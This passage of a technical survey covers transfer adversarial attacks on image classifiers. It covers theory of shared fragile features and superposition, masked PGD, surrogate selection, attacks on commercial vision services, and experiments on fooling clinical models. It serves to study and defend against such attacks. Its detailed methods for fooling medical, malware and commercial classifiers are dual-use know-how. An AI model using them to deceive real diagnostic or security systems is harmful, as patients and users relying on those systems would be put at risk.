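Some attacks don't need a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues subtracted the average image of a 3 from the average image of a 7 and moved images of the digits along the difference. This cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. An outsider with different examples of the same two classes could estimate the same averages.

### Shared fragile features

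Separately trained models may have similar boundaries because they learn the same patterns from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any number computed from the input. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature $f$ is useful if the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero. It is also fragile if an attacker's permitted changes can push that average below zero. Ordinary training favors useful features, whether or not they are fragile.

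To show that fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered CIFAR-10 photographs until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label. They then trained a new network on the altered photographs with those labels. The new network still correctly labelled 43.7% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. It could have learned this only from the subtle changes, because everything a person could see in the training photographs was paired with the wrong label.

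Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on such a set, made with a ResNet-50. Attacks built on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the set. They conclude that attacks transfer because models trained on independent samples from one distribution tend to share fragile features. They accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

Two accurate models can still rely on different features. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of threes and sevens so that two central pixels had the same sign in sevens and opposite signs in threes, a relation that a quadratic model can use but a linear model can't. Before this change, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, but attacks on one didn't work on the other. Attacks could similarly fail to transfer if a hospital's model relied on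 a scanner artefact that the attacker's images lack.

A newer account explains why the same data can lead to either high or low transfer. Networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so a change aimed at one also affects others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks with fewer internal dimensions than classes. When the input values were independent, each training run arranged the features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the values occurred in linked pairs, 33% did. Stronger correlations across all classes forced nearly the same arrangement every time, and transfer rose to 98%.

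In all three conditions, the surrogate and victim were trained on data from the same distribution, so a shared distribution alone does not guarantee transfer. The data also have to lead both models to learn the same internal arrangement. These transfer rates come from toy networks. Stevinson and colleagues showed that attacks on image classifiers follow the overlaps between classes, and that these overlaps are similar across training runs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives evidence from a ResNet-18 that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples.

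### What to expect when the training data differ

These accounts imply that overlap between two data sets matters less than whether they follow the same distribution. Two sets of scans with no patient in common could produce well-aligned models if the patients, scanners and diagnostic rules were alike. Overlap should matter more when the models are complex enough to fit peculiarities of individual examples.

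Zhang and colleagues propose that models trained on sufficiently different distributions will usually have less similar gradients. They prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer, which falls as gradient similarity falls. They count a transfer as successful if both models label an input correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues altered the surrogate's CIFAR-10 training data and attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with PGD at a budget of 8/255. Attacks from a surrogate trained on unaltered data succeeded in 79.9% of cases. Covering random parts of the training images reduced this to 63.9% at the heaviest setting. Moving 10% of each label's weight to the other classes, with the images unchanged, reduced it to 47.5%. They infer that changes to labels may harm alignment more than changes to images. If so, differences in diagnostic rules could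 weaken a surrogate for a clinical model more than differences in scanners. But these alterations are artificial, and none reproduces the difference between two hospitals.

Recent theory treats the victim as unknown from the start. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, imagine that the attacker draws surrogates from one distribution of models while the victim comes from another. They point out that a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer differ in this sense even when trained on the same data. Their upper bound on the attack's expected failure on the victim has three parts:

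- its failure on the surrogates;
- a penalty if small further changes to the input would spoil the attack;
- a penalty for the discrepancy between the two distributions of models.

The attacker can measure the first two parts but not the third. Zheng and colleagues try to reduce the third part by using surrogates with different weaknesses. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) similarly favours many simple and diverse surrogates, on theoretical grounds.

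*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), on attacks against models that process both images and text, includes a bound that shows how quickly a guarantee can disappear. Suppose an attack has an average score of $\mu$ across a range of surrogate conditions, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the victim behaves like a mixture of the same conditions in different proportions, its expected score is at least

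$$\mu - \sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma$$

where $\kappa$ limits how far the proportions differ. With $\mu = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the guaranteed score is 0.4 at $\kappa = 1$ and zero at $\kappa = 9$. If the victim was trained on a kind of image that no surrogate condition represents, the bound guarantees nothing. The attack might still work, but the attacker would have no proof of it beforehand.

None of these bounds can be used to calculate an attack's success rate from the percentage of training examples that models share. Measurements also suggest that no single rule covers all attacks. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which trained each detector only once, a shared network design mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The pretraining result is relevant to medicine because many developers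 there start from the same public networks.

### Where the theory stops

Gradient alignment compares the loss of two models for the same correct label. If the label sets differ, the surrogate's loss may depend on a distinction that the victim doesn't make, as with the patient's 0–10 pain scale and the hospital's five labels. Richards and colleagues start from this problem and run experiments with unequal label sets.

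Malware raises a different difficulty, because the theory assumes that an attacker can change every input value by a small amount. A feature recording whether an app requests a certain permission can only be 0 or 1. Demontis and colleagues also allowed their attacker only to add features, since removing one might break the program. If the three values in the earlier example were such features, all absent at first, an attack computed on the surrogate would add only the second. That would lower both scores from 0.5 to −0.5 and fool both models. If the second feature were already present, the attack would add nothing. Limits on file changes can therefore help or hinder transfer, and the cosine between full gradients doesn't show which.

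The type of change also affects which victim models are vulnerable. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to fool on handwritten digits, where the attack changed nearly every pixel slightly and so reached some threshold in most trees. They were much harder to fool on Android malware, where the attack changed only a few features.

In a system with several stages, the relevant function runs from the original input to the final decision. An attacker who knows how a hospital resizes its images can include that step in the surrogate. Other stages, such as a check against a list of known malicious files, have no useful gradient, and a file may have to pass all of them. Some image systems use a purifier, a program that tries to remove adversarial changes before classification. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* recommends surrogates that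 are sensitive to relatively few pixels, because an attack spread over many pixels may depend on changes that the victim's purifier smooths away.

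## Experiments on standard image sets with unequal data and labels

Theory can't predict an attack's success rate from the percentage of training images shared, so Richards and colleagues measured how overlap affects success, varying data overlap and class overlap separately. Their attacker has one chance and needs a minimum success rate, so an attack's predictability matters as well as its strength.

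### Separating shared images from shared labels

Removing images from a surrogate's training set reduces its overlap with the victim's data, but it also makes the surrogate a worse classifier. To separate these effects, Richards and colleagues gave every model half of the available labels and training images. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, each model had 50 labels. The surrogate and victim could share all 50 labels or only a few.

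Within the shared classes, they set the data overlap at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If both models had the label "cat", at 0% overlap the surrogate trained on one half of the cat photographs and the victim on the other half. At 100%, both trained on the same half. The number of labels and the size of the training set stayed the same.

The surrogate and victim always had the same architecture, a version of ResNet. Richards and colleagues trained both from scratch, ran PGD on the surrogate with $\epsilon = 0.3$ and up to 1,000 steps, and tested the altered images on the victim. They measured success as the percentage-point drop in the victim's accuracy on test images from the shared classes.

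Richards and colleagues tested five levels of each kind of overlap, which makes 25 combinations. They usually ran each combination five times, with a new random choice of classes and images each time. For CIFAR-100, this meant training 250 models, which took about 312 hours on a graphics processor.

### How success varied with overlap

Richards and colleagues expected attacks to work better when the models shared more classes and images. They tested this with correlation coefficients, which range from −1 (success falls linearly as overlap rises) to 1 (success rises linearly), with 0 meaning no linear relation.

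| Image set | Labels per model | Correlation of success with class overlap | Correlation of success with data overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fashion-MNIST** (items of clothing) | 5 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| **CIFAR-10** | 5 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| **CIFAR-100** | 50 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| **Mini-ImageNet** (100 ImageNet classes, small images) | 50 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On the two sets with few classes, class overlap helped the attacker much more than data overlap did. On CIFAR-10, attacks did better with no images shared than with all images shared. On the two sets with 100 classes, data overlap strongly predicted success, while class overlap predicted it only weakly and in opposite directions on the two sets.

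Some of these differences may be due to chance. If each correlation for the two larger sets comes from 25 averages, it must be above about 0.40 or below about −0.40 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. The data-overlap correlations of 0.81 and 0.82 are well above this threshold, but the class-overlap correlations of −0.31 and 0.22 are not significant. The evidence that shared images help an attacker is therefore quite good for the larger sets. The evidence that shared classes hurt the attacker on CIFAR-100 is weak, and Richards and colleagues had no theory to explain it.

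Attack success can also peak at intermediate levels of overlap, which a single correlation does not show. On Mini-ImageNet, success was 35 points when the models shared half of their classes and three-quarters of their images, higher than for any neighbouring combination. An attacker who learned that the overlap was somewhat higher than expected could not assume that the attack would work better.

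Results also varied more between runs when the models shared few classes. Part of this variation comes from the measurement. If two CIFAR-100 models share only two classes, the test uses just 200 images, and the result depends heavily on which classes are randomly chosen. One run might use two kinds of tree, and another a tree and a bicycle. But an attacker who doesn't know the victim's labels faces the same uncertainty. Richards and colleagues conclude that a cautious attacker should plan for the lower end of the range, which may fall below the minimum success rate even if the average is above it.

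### Masked PGD

Ordinary PGD pushes an image towards whichever wrong label is easiest to reach on the surrogate. If the surrogate has labels for both beagles and terriers, for example, an attack on a photograph of a beagle may push it towards "terrier". This may not change the prediction of a victim model that has a label for beagles but none for terriers.

Richards and colleagues designed masked PGD to prevent an attack from depending on any one label. For each image, it works as follows:

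1. The surrogate computes a score for every label.
2. A random mask hides some of the labels by multiplying their scores by zero, so they no longer affect the gradient.
3. The attack computes the gradient from the remaining scores, adds a small step to the change $\delta$, and cuts off anything beyond $\epsilon$.
4. It repeats steps 1 to 3 with new random masks and averages the resulting changes.
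5. It does all of this again for the next PGD step.

With $T$ masks, the average in step 4 is

$$\delta_{avg} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \max\big(\min(\delta_j, \epsilon), -\epsilon\big)$$

where $\delta_j$ is the change after the $j$-th mask. In the example, some masks hide "terrier", so the average also includes pushes towards other labels, which the victim is more likely to have.

The method is slow. Richards and colleagues used 100 masks for each of 250 PGD steps, after checking that ordinary PGD did no worse with 250 steps than with 1,000. They report a total of 250,000 gradient calculations, but 250 times 100 is 25,000. The masked experiments took about 3,700 more hours of computing.

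With masked PGD, success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet rose steadily with data overlap but hardly changed with class overlap. An attacker could therefore train two models that share few classes and no images, run masked PGD from one to the other, and treat the result as the least they should expect against the real victim. This would take less than a twentieth of the work of testing every combination.

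The lower bound that Richards and colleagues report is an empirical estimate, not a proven bound. It rests on a pattern in a few image sets, and a real victim could be harder to fool than the attacker's own second model. The attacker also makes the estimate with their own images, so it can't measure how much the victim's images differ from them.

### How far the results reach

The experiments favor the attacker. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. This is almost five times the common limit of 16/255 and thirty times the 1% that Bortsova and colleagues allowed for clinical images. A doctor would notice such a change at once. The shared architecture also helps the attacker.

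The split between surrogate and victim favours the attacker even more. Even at 0% data overlap, the two training sets are random halves of one collection, with the same cameras, image sizes and labelling rules. Two hospitals with no patients in common could differ much more. A shared class in these experiments also has the same definition for both models, whereas a patient's 0–10 pain scale and a hospital's five labels only partly correspond. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that real label sets are likely to overlap in more complicated ways.

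They used no medical images or malware. They also tested part of the full ImageNet set, with 2, 50 and 100 shared classes, and saw the same general trend for masked PGD. But they could do only one run per combination, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to chance. They estimated that a full study with repeats would take about 40,000 hours on one graphics processor, or four and a half years.

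### Images from different sources

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tested surrogates trained on images from a different source than the victim's. They had been trying to attack the commercial services of large technology companies and realised they did not know what data to train a surrogate on. Their DUMB framework classifies attacks by whether the attacker's model matches the victim's in data source, architecture and class balance. This gives eight cases, from a full match to a mismatch in all three.

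The experiments used photographs from both Bing and Google for three tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women). Removing duplicates and bad images left 10,000 per task from each search engine. Training three kinds of network on each search engine's images at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, gave 24 models per task. Each model served as a surrogate against all 24. With seven computed attacks and six simple image changes, such as blurring or adding a black square, this made almost 13,000 tests.

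A difference in architecture between the surrogate and victim hurt the attacker most, and most computed attacks nearly failed in these cases. Simple image changes sometimes did better than the computed attacks, mainly when the architectures differed. The strongest attack overall was a version of FGSM designed to transfer. On Mini-ImageNet, however, Richards and colleagues had found that another method designed to transfer offered only small gains over PGD in some combinations, but their two models always had the same architecture.

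The source of the images had a smaller and less consistent effect. In the men and women task, with a 20/80 class balance, attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained victims worked better than the reverse. The Google-trained models were also less accurate, so they may have been easier to fool. Bing and Google photographs of cats are probably more alike than scans from two hospitals, especially after the same people have cleaned both sets.

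When the victim model was trained on four times as many images of women as of men, attackers could easily get it to classify a photograph of a man as a woman, but the reverse was extremely hard. Alecci and colleagues see this as a warning for malware detection, where malicious files are usually the minority and attackers want them classified as benign. However, their tasks all had two labels and they allowed perturbation budgets of up to 0.3, so the results may not apply to classifiers with many labels or to smaller changes.

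Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the framework to five detectors of faked face images. PGD with a budget of 9/255 succeeded on 99.6% of images in the white-box case and 89.8% with a different architecture. On images from another data set, it succeeded on 65.1% with the same architecture and 66.7% with a different one. They conclude that attackers don't need the defender's data, but they trained all the surrogates and victims on one data set and took only the attacked images from the other. The detectors also classified the unfamiliar images less accurately without any attack (an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.95), so some of the apparent successes may be ordinary errors.

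In another test of deepfake detectors, an attack's success depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* reports that one attack succeeded on an average of only 7.2% of images when a single surrogate produced it, but that for the median victim, a version from at least one surrogate worked for 96.9% of images. An attacker who can try every version and see the answers could come close to 96.9%. Richards and colleagues' attacker, who gets one attempt and no feedback, has to pick a version blindly and should expect a success rate closer to 7.2%.

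### When models train on attacked images

Richards and colleagues also repeated their Mini-ImageNet experiment with adversarial training for both surrogate and victim. Victims with adversarial training were less accurate under attack than ordinary victims in every combination, by as much as 5.9 percentage points, even though the training is meant to protect them. The loss was smallest when the two models shared all their classes and images. It grew as they shared fewer classes, but the overlap in images made hardly any difference. They suggest that adversarial training had fitted the victim too closely to the kind of attack it could generate from its own classes.

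Lower accuracy before the attack is a less surprising explanation for part of the loss. In a hypothetical case, an ordinary victim might fall from 60% to 35%, while an adversarially trained one falls from 50% to 30%. The second victim ends up 5 points lower even though the attack removed fewer points. Richards and colleagues report that attacks generally removed fewer points after adversarial training, so the protected victims must have been less accurate on unaltered images. A patient or customer is still worse off with such a model, but the figure of 5.9 points does not show that adversarial training made attacks more effective.

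Richards and colleagues had halved their training sets to control the overlap, and the small size of these sets may have contributed. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* proves that, for a simple linear classifier, adversarial training against certain attacks can lower accuracy under attack when training examples are few, and it finds the same effect in experiments on real images.

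Their surrogate was also adversarially trained, which may have helped the attacker. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks built on ordinary surrogates added little against adversarially trained victims, and that attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates added little against ordinary victims, so the attacker benefits when the surrogate and victim have the same kind of training. *Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarially trained surrogates on ImageNet produced stronger transfer attacks than ordinary ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear link on CIFAR-10 between how well a surrogate resisted white-box attacks and how well attacks built on it transferred. That comparison used ten models, one from each tenth of a ranking of 68, which is too few to rule out a moderate link.

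Measuring what adversarial training does for the defender alone requires ordinarily trained surrogates. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) used this setup to extend the DUMB framework to 240 victims with ten kinds of training, nine of which included attacked or noisy images. In about 130,000 tests, this training usually helped, but in 20.5% of assessments it made the attack more successful. In those cases, the success rate rose by an average of 36% of its original value, for example from 10% to 13.6%. Nearly three-quarters of these cases involved attacks that had originally succeeded less than 20% of the time, and strong attacks rarely benefited.

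Marchiori and colleagues found that 32.0% of all failures occurred when architecture and class balance differed, and 28.7% when the data source differed as well. These percentages are shares of the failures, not failure rates, and each case makes up a quarter of all pairings in the design. For a fairer comparison across all cases, pairs with different architectures made up two-thirds of the pairings but had 81% of the failures. Pairs with different data sources made up half of the pairings and had 48% of the failures, about what chance would give. In these tests, a mismatch in architecture made adversarial training less reliable, but a mismatch between Bing and Google did not.

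Serrano and colleagues trained detectors on three kinds of attack from five architectures. This cut the average success of attacks from a different architecture from 68.7% to 6.2% on images from the familiar data set, but on images from the other data set, success rose slightly, from 55.8% to 57.0%. The result fits Richards and colleagues' idea that the protection is specific to the data the defender trained on, although the cause of the mismatch is different. None of these later studies varied class overlap and data overlap separately, so none replicates the original experiment.

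### Models with no labels in common

An attacker may be able to make a victim model predict a chosen wrong label even if the surrogate model doesn't have that label. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?* by dividing 30 groups of ImageNet classes between attacker and victim. In one test, the attacker had "lizard", "house cat" and "small vehicle", while the victim had "snake", "big cat" and "large vehicle".

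The attacker first sends unaltered photographs from the surrogate's classes to the victim and records the labels it returns. If the victim labels many lizards "snake", the attacker can use "lizard" as a proxy for "snake". The attacker then takes a photograph of something else, such as a monkey, and alters it until the surrogate's internal layers respond as they would to a lizard. The attacker hopes the victim will label the altered picture "snake".

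With a budget of 16/255, this attack worked on an average of 56.5% of images across six victims with different architectures. Using "small vehicle" as a substitute for "large vehicle" worked on 65.3% of images, compared with 6.2% when the attack aimed only at the surrogate's final output. Using "boat" as the substitute worked on 2.1%, although the victim had labelled many boats as large vehicles. Success also depended on the starting image, with the snake attack working on 84% of monkey images and 32% of clothing images. In a second test, where the two models' classes had less in common, the best substitute worked on 44.8% of images.

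These results concern targeted attacks, which are harder than making the victim give any wrong answer. The best vehicle attack caused an error of any kind on 75.8% of images, and even the boat attack did so on 59.9%. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a classifier may therefore not need matching labels.

The first step requires the victim's answers, which the attacker can't get in the no-query setting. Inkawhich and colleagues think an attentive attacker could sometimes guess the right substitutes, because most of the links were intuitive and stayed much the same when the victim's architecture changed. Guessing is easier with lizards and snakes than with medical grades. The failure with boats also shows that even a correct guess about the victim's answers may not lead to a successful attack.

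They also attacked models that recognise 365 kinds of place, using surrogates trained on ImageNet. Of the 20 target labels they chose, 12 had no exact equivalent in ImageNet. "Mountain tent" worked as a substitute for "campsite" on 59.5% of images. They chose the 20 because their links to ImageNet labels looked promising, so the average over all 365 labels would probably be lower.

### Commercial image services

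Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked four services whose data and design they did not know: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They trained surrogates on ten ImageNet classes with about 500 photographs each. They then altered 200 photographs with each of 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method, producing 36,000 images. They used the services' answers only to score the results, so the attacks fit the no-query setting.

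Scoring was difficult because each service returns several labels from its own long list. Rekognition might return "sports", "sphere" and "baseball" for a baseball, with a confidence for each. Mao and colleagues made a list of acceptable labels by hand for every class and service, and ignored returned labels below a confidence threshold. An altered image counted as misclassified if none of the remaining labels was acceptable. If an acceptable label had been left off the list, an attack would look more successful than it was.

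On average, Google's service misclassified 23.2% of the altered images, Baidu's 19.3%, Amazon's 7.1% and Alibaba's 6.4%. An attacker who picked a method at random could expect these rates. The rates also include photographs that a service would have misclassified without any attack. Mao and colleagues warn against using them to rank the services, because the thresholds and lists of labels differed.

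The choice of attack method mattered more than any property of the surrogate. One-step FGSM produced a misclassification rate about 7 points higher than PGD did, which fits the laboratory finding that many small steps can overfit an attack to the surrogate. Attack success did not consistently rise or fall with surrogate depth. Among four VGG networks, the 16-layer version worked better than those with 11, 13 and 19 layers, which conflicts with Demontis and colleagues' advice to choose simple surrogates.

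Starting from a pretrained network made the surrogates about 5% more accurate. It slightly reduced the share of images that the services misclassified, but made the services more likely to repeat the surrogate's particular mistake. Mao and colleagues conclude that "similarity" between two models is hard to define in a way that predicts transfer. Gradient alignment avoids this problem in theory, but an outsider can't measure it on a commercial service.

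They also tried an attack that used no gradients. They moved every input value up or down by 0.1 at random, drawing new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. Google's service misclassified 39.1% of these images, Baidu's 36.7%, Alibaba's 25.4% and Amazon's 16.5%, well above the averages for the computed attacks. A large random change can evidently make a classifier mislabel an image whether or not the surrogate resembles that classifier. Richards and colleagues allowed changes three times as large, so some of the success they measured may have had little to do with similarities between the surrogate and the target. Repeating their experiment with random patterns of the same size, and again with a budget of 16/255 or less, would show how much.

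## Experiments on clinical images

A large random change can make a classifier fail whether or not the attacker has a good surrogate, so a transfer experiment needs a control with noise of the same size. In their study of medical images, Bortsova and colleagues created this control by shuffling each attack's pixel changes into random positions. Shuffling keeps the same changes but removes the pattern that came from the surrogate's gradient. If the victim model fails on the attack but not on the shuffled version, the pattern must have caused the failure.

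### Eyes, chests and lymph nodes

The study covered three tasks. One model classified photographs of the retina by whether a patient with diabetes needed a specialist, another checked chest X-rays for 14 kinds of abnormality, and a third checked small patches of microscope images for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The images came from public collections of 88,702 photographs, 112,120 X-rays and 327,680 patches.

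After setting aside test images, Bortsova and colleagues randomly split each collection into two halves with no patients in common. Each half of the eye collection contained about 39,000 photographs. They always trained the victim on the first half, and trained the surrogate on the same half, the other half, or only half of the other half. Both models used either the Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121 architecture, and in this experiment both started from random weights. The attacker never queried the victim.

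The attacks were FGSM and a 20-step PGD, with $\epsilon = 0.02$ on a scale from −1 to 1. At that $\epsilon$, the shuffled noise lowered the victim's AUC by at most 0.01. The attacks lowered it far more, as the table shows. Each figure is the victim's AUC averaged over both attacks and both architectures, and 0.5 is chance level.

| Surrogate | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node patches |
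|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| **Same architecture, same images** | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| **Same architecture, separate images** | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| **Same architecture, half as many separate images** | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| **Different architecture, same images** | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| **Different architecture, separate images** | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| **Different architecture, half as many separate images** | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

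When the two models shared an architecture, training them on separate sets of patients weakened the attack in all three fields. The effect was largest for lymph node images, where the attack lowered AUC by 0.20 instead of 0.46. When the architectures differed, using separate patients made little further difference for X-rays and lymph node images, but it still mattered for eye images.

For eye photographs, halving the surrogate's training set weakened the attack more than switching to other patients did. The attack lowered the target's AUC by 0.42 when the surrogate was trained on the target's own training images, by 0.30 when it was trained on images of other patients, and by 0.11 when it had half as many of those. The surrogate trained on fewer images was probably just a worse classifier. Training a model to grade eye photographs from random starting weights seems to take a lot of data,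 since one trained that way on 3,900 photographs reached an AUC of only 0.61. Richards and colleagues had kept the size of the training set fixed to avoid mixing the effect of less data with the effect of different patients.

The table's last row represents an outsider who doesn't know the victim's architecture and has a smaller set of images from other patients. This attacker lowers the AUC by 0.06 for eye images and X-rays and by 0.16 for lymph node images. The test is still fairly generous to the attacker, because both halves of the data came from one collection, as in Richards and colleagues' experiments.

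With shared images, raising the FGSM budget from $\epsilon = 0.01$ to $\epsilon = 0.04$ lowered the eye model's AUC from 0.56 to 0.32, averaged over matching and different architectures. But the changes were faintly visible in X-rays at 0.02 and noticeable in the other two kinds of image above that. Bortsova and colleagues judged visibility by eye and with a standard measure of image similarity, though they would have preferred a blinded test with medical experts. Earlier work with white-box attacks had concluded that medical models are easier to fool than models for ordinary photographs. Bortsova and colleagues doubt that this holds for an attacker without the victim's parameters, who may have to make visible changes before the attack works well.

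### Starting from ImageNet

Bortsova and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to study how the common practice of starting from ImageNet weights affects transfer. They trained each architecture from ImageNet weights and from random weights, then attacked every combination. The surrogate and victim were trained on the same medical images in this test. The table gives the victim's AUC when the two models also had the same architecture.

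| Victim started from | Surrogate started from | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| **ImageNet** | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| **ImageNet** | Random weights | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| **Random weights** | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| **Random weights** | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| **Random weights** | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

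When both eye models started from ImageNet weights, the attack reversed the victim model's ranking, so that almost every healthy eye scored higher than every diseased one.

Two mechanisms could explain this. Pretrained networks of the same architecture start from identical weights, so they may learn similar features. They may also keep some of what they learned from ImageNet. Identical starting weights can't fully explain the result, because the pretrained eye model's AUC still fell from 0.94 to 0.24 when the surrogate had a different architecture and therefore different starting weights.

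Bortsova and colleagues also noticed that transfer rose most where pretraining had improved accuracy most. Pretraining raised the AUC on unaltered images by 0.08 for eyes and 0.03 for X-rays. For lymph nodes it brought no gain, and attacks between pretrained models did less damage than attacks between models trained from random weights. The researchers suggest that a network keeps more of its ImageNet features when those features are useful for the new task. This explanation is plausible, but the pattern comes from three data sets.

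Pretraining did not weaken the eye model against every surrogate, since its AUC fell only to 0.80 against one that had started from random weights. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim started is still better off with an ImageNet-pretrained surrogate, at least for eye photographs. That surrogate lowers the AUC to 0.00 if the victim was also pretrained and to 0.63 if it wasn't, while a randomly started surrogate lowers it to 0.44 if the victim also started from random weights and to 0.80 if it was pretrained.

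### Victims with little data

A small hospital that builds its own model may have only a few thousand labelled images. To imitate this, Bortsova and colleagues trained victims on a tenth of the first half of each collection, which came to about 3,900 eye photographs, 4,000 X-rays or 14,900 lymph node patches. They trained the surrogates on all of the second half, so each surrogate had about ten times as many images as its victim and shared none with it.

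When the architectures matched, the pretrained eye model's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. The attacker therefore needed only many similar photographs and the same public starting weights, not the victim's own photographs. With a different architecture, the AUC still fell to 0.45. The drop was much smaller in the other fields, from 0.69 to 0.58 for the pretrained X-ray model and from 0.79 to 0.73 for the pretrained lymph node model.

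The AUC of the eye model that started from random weights fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but the model was already too inaccurate for clinical use, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Poor accuracy isn't the only reason the attacks had little effect on these small models. The lymph node model that started from random weights had an AUC of 0.81, which fell only to 0.78. Its counterpart trained on ten times as many patches fell from 0.87 to 0.67 against the same kind of surrogate. A network trained on few examples may learn features specific to those examples, which a surrogate trained on other patients would not share.

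Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers keep design details private and consider going without pretraining if this doesn't reduce performance much. For eye photographs, removing ImageNet pretraining lowered AUC by 0.08 with the larger training set and by 0.27 with the small one. Losses this large would harm patients every day in order to make a rare attack harder.

### X-rays from different collections

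None of these experiments tested a surrogate trained on images from another source. Ghamizi and colleagues came closer with chest X-rays. The 16 earlier studies they reviewed had all drawn their conclusions from a single collection. Ghamizi and colleagues used six public DenseNet-121 models, five trained on different collections and one on a combination of three, and tested PGD attacks crafted on one model against another. All six models had the same 18 outputs, so the training data differed while the labels stayed nearly the same. The perturbation budget was 1/255, less than half of what Bortsova and colleagues allowed, and the attacked X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

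An X-ray can show several diseases, so Ghamizi and colleagues measured whether a model's most probable labels still included the right ones under attack. When only the top label counted, the model trained on NIH images did best, with an average accuracy of 15.4%, about ten times that of the model trained on the CheXpert collection. The combined model did best when the top three labels counted, at 35.6%. The researchers conclude that earlier reports of a 100% success rate for PGD on chest X-rays don't generalise.

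Some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with the attack. A model trained on another collection has learned to label somewhat differently, so its predictions would differ from the NIH labels on some unaltered X-rays too. All these models had an average AUC above 0.79, but AUC doesn't measure how often their top label was correct before the attack. The attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. In a separate test, the accuracy of the top label rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget grew eightfold, although a larger budget shouldn't weaken an attack that uses it well. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

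### High transfer rates without medical training

Curl and colleagues (2026) found much higher success rates in tests of 3,500 combinations of data set, surrogate, victim, attack and budget. The images were skin lesions, retinas, tissue samples and chest X-rays. They tested the four convolutional networks and three vision transformers only within their own group, so no attack had to transfer between the two types. When the victim was a different model from the surrogate, attacks succeeded on 75.5 to 79.0% of images for the convolutional networks, depending on the budget, and on 91.4 to 92.8% for the transformers.

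These rates hardly changed as the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255. Curl and colleagues infer that attack success depends little on perturbation size, and that researchers should therefore report image quality alongside success rates. The advice is sensible, but a simpler explanation for the steady rates is that the networks had no training on medical images and their ordinary errors count as successes for the attacker. A model that guesses evenly is wrong 86% of the time among the seven skin labels and 89% of the time among the nine tissue types. The study gives no error rate for unaltered images, but if the models already misclassified most of them, a larger budget could have added few new errors.

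Bortsova and colleagues found the opposite in models that could do their task, since quadrupling the budget lowered the eye model's AUC from 0.56 to 0.32. A shuffled-noise control would help show how much of Curl and colleagues' 75 to 93% came from the attacks.

The attacks probably had some effect. Convolutional networks mislabelled about 93 to 94% of images when the attacker used the networks' own gradients, well above the rate for transferred attacks, so the gradients mattered at least there. One comparison between attack methods is harder to accept. Averaged over all the models, six of the seven methods transferred to about 81% of images, while the seventh, which combined the gradients of all the surrogates in a group, reached 92.3%. But every model in the group served as both surrogate and victim, so the attacker apparently had the victim's gradients too, which would make the seventh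 method a white-box attack.

In this experiment, the surrogate and victim were standard networks that were trained on the same non-medical data and had not yet been adapted to medicine. The percentages are therefore not estimates of the risk to a clinical classifier.

### Attacks made from everyday photographs

Fine-tuning may leave much of a network unchanged, so an attacker might not need medical images to attack it. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, tested this on models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned to classify skin lesions, chest X-rays or OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section.

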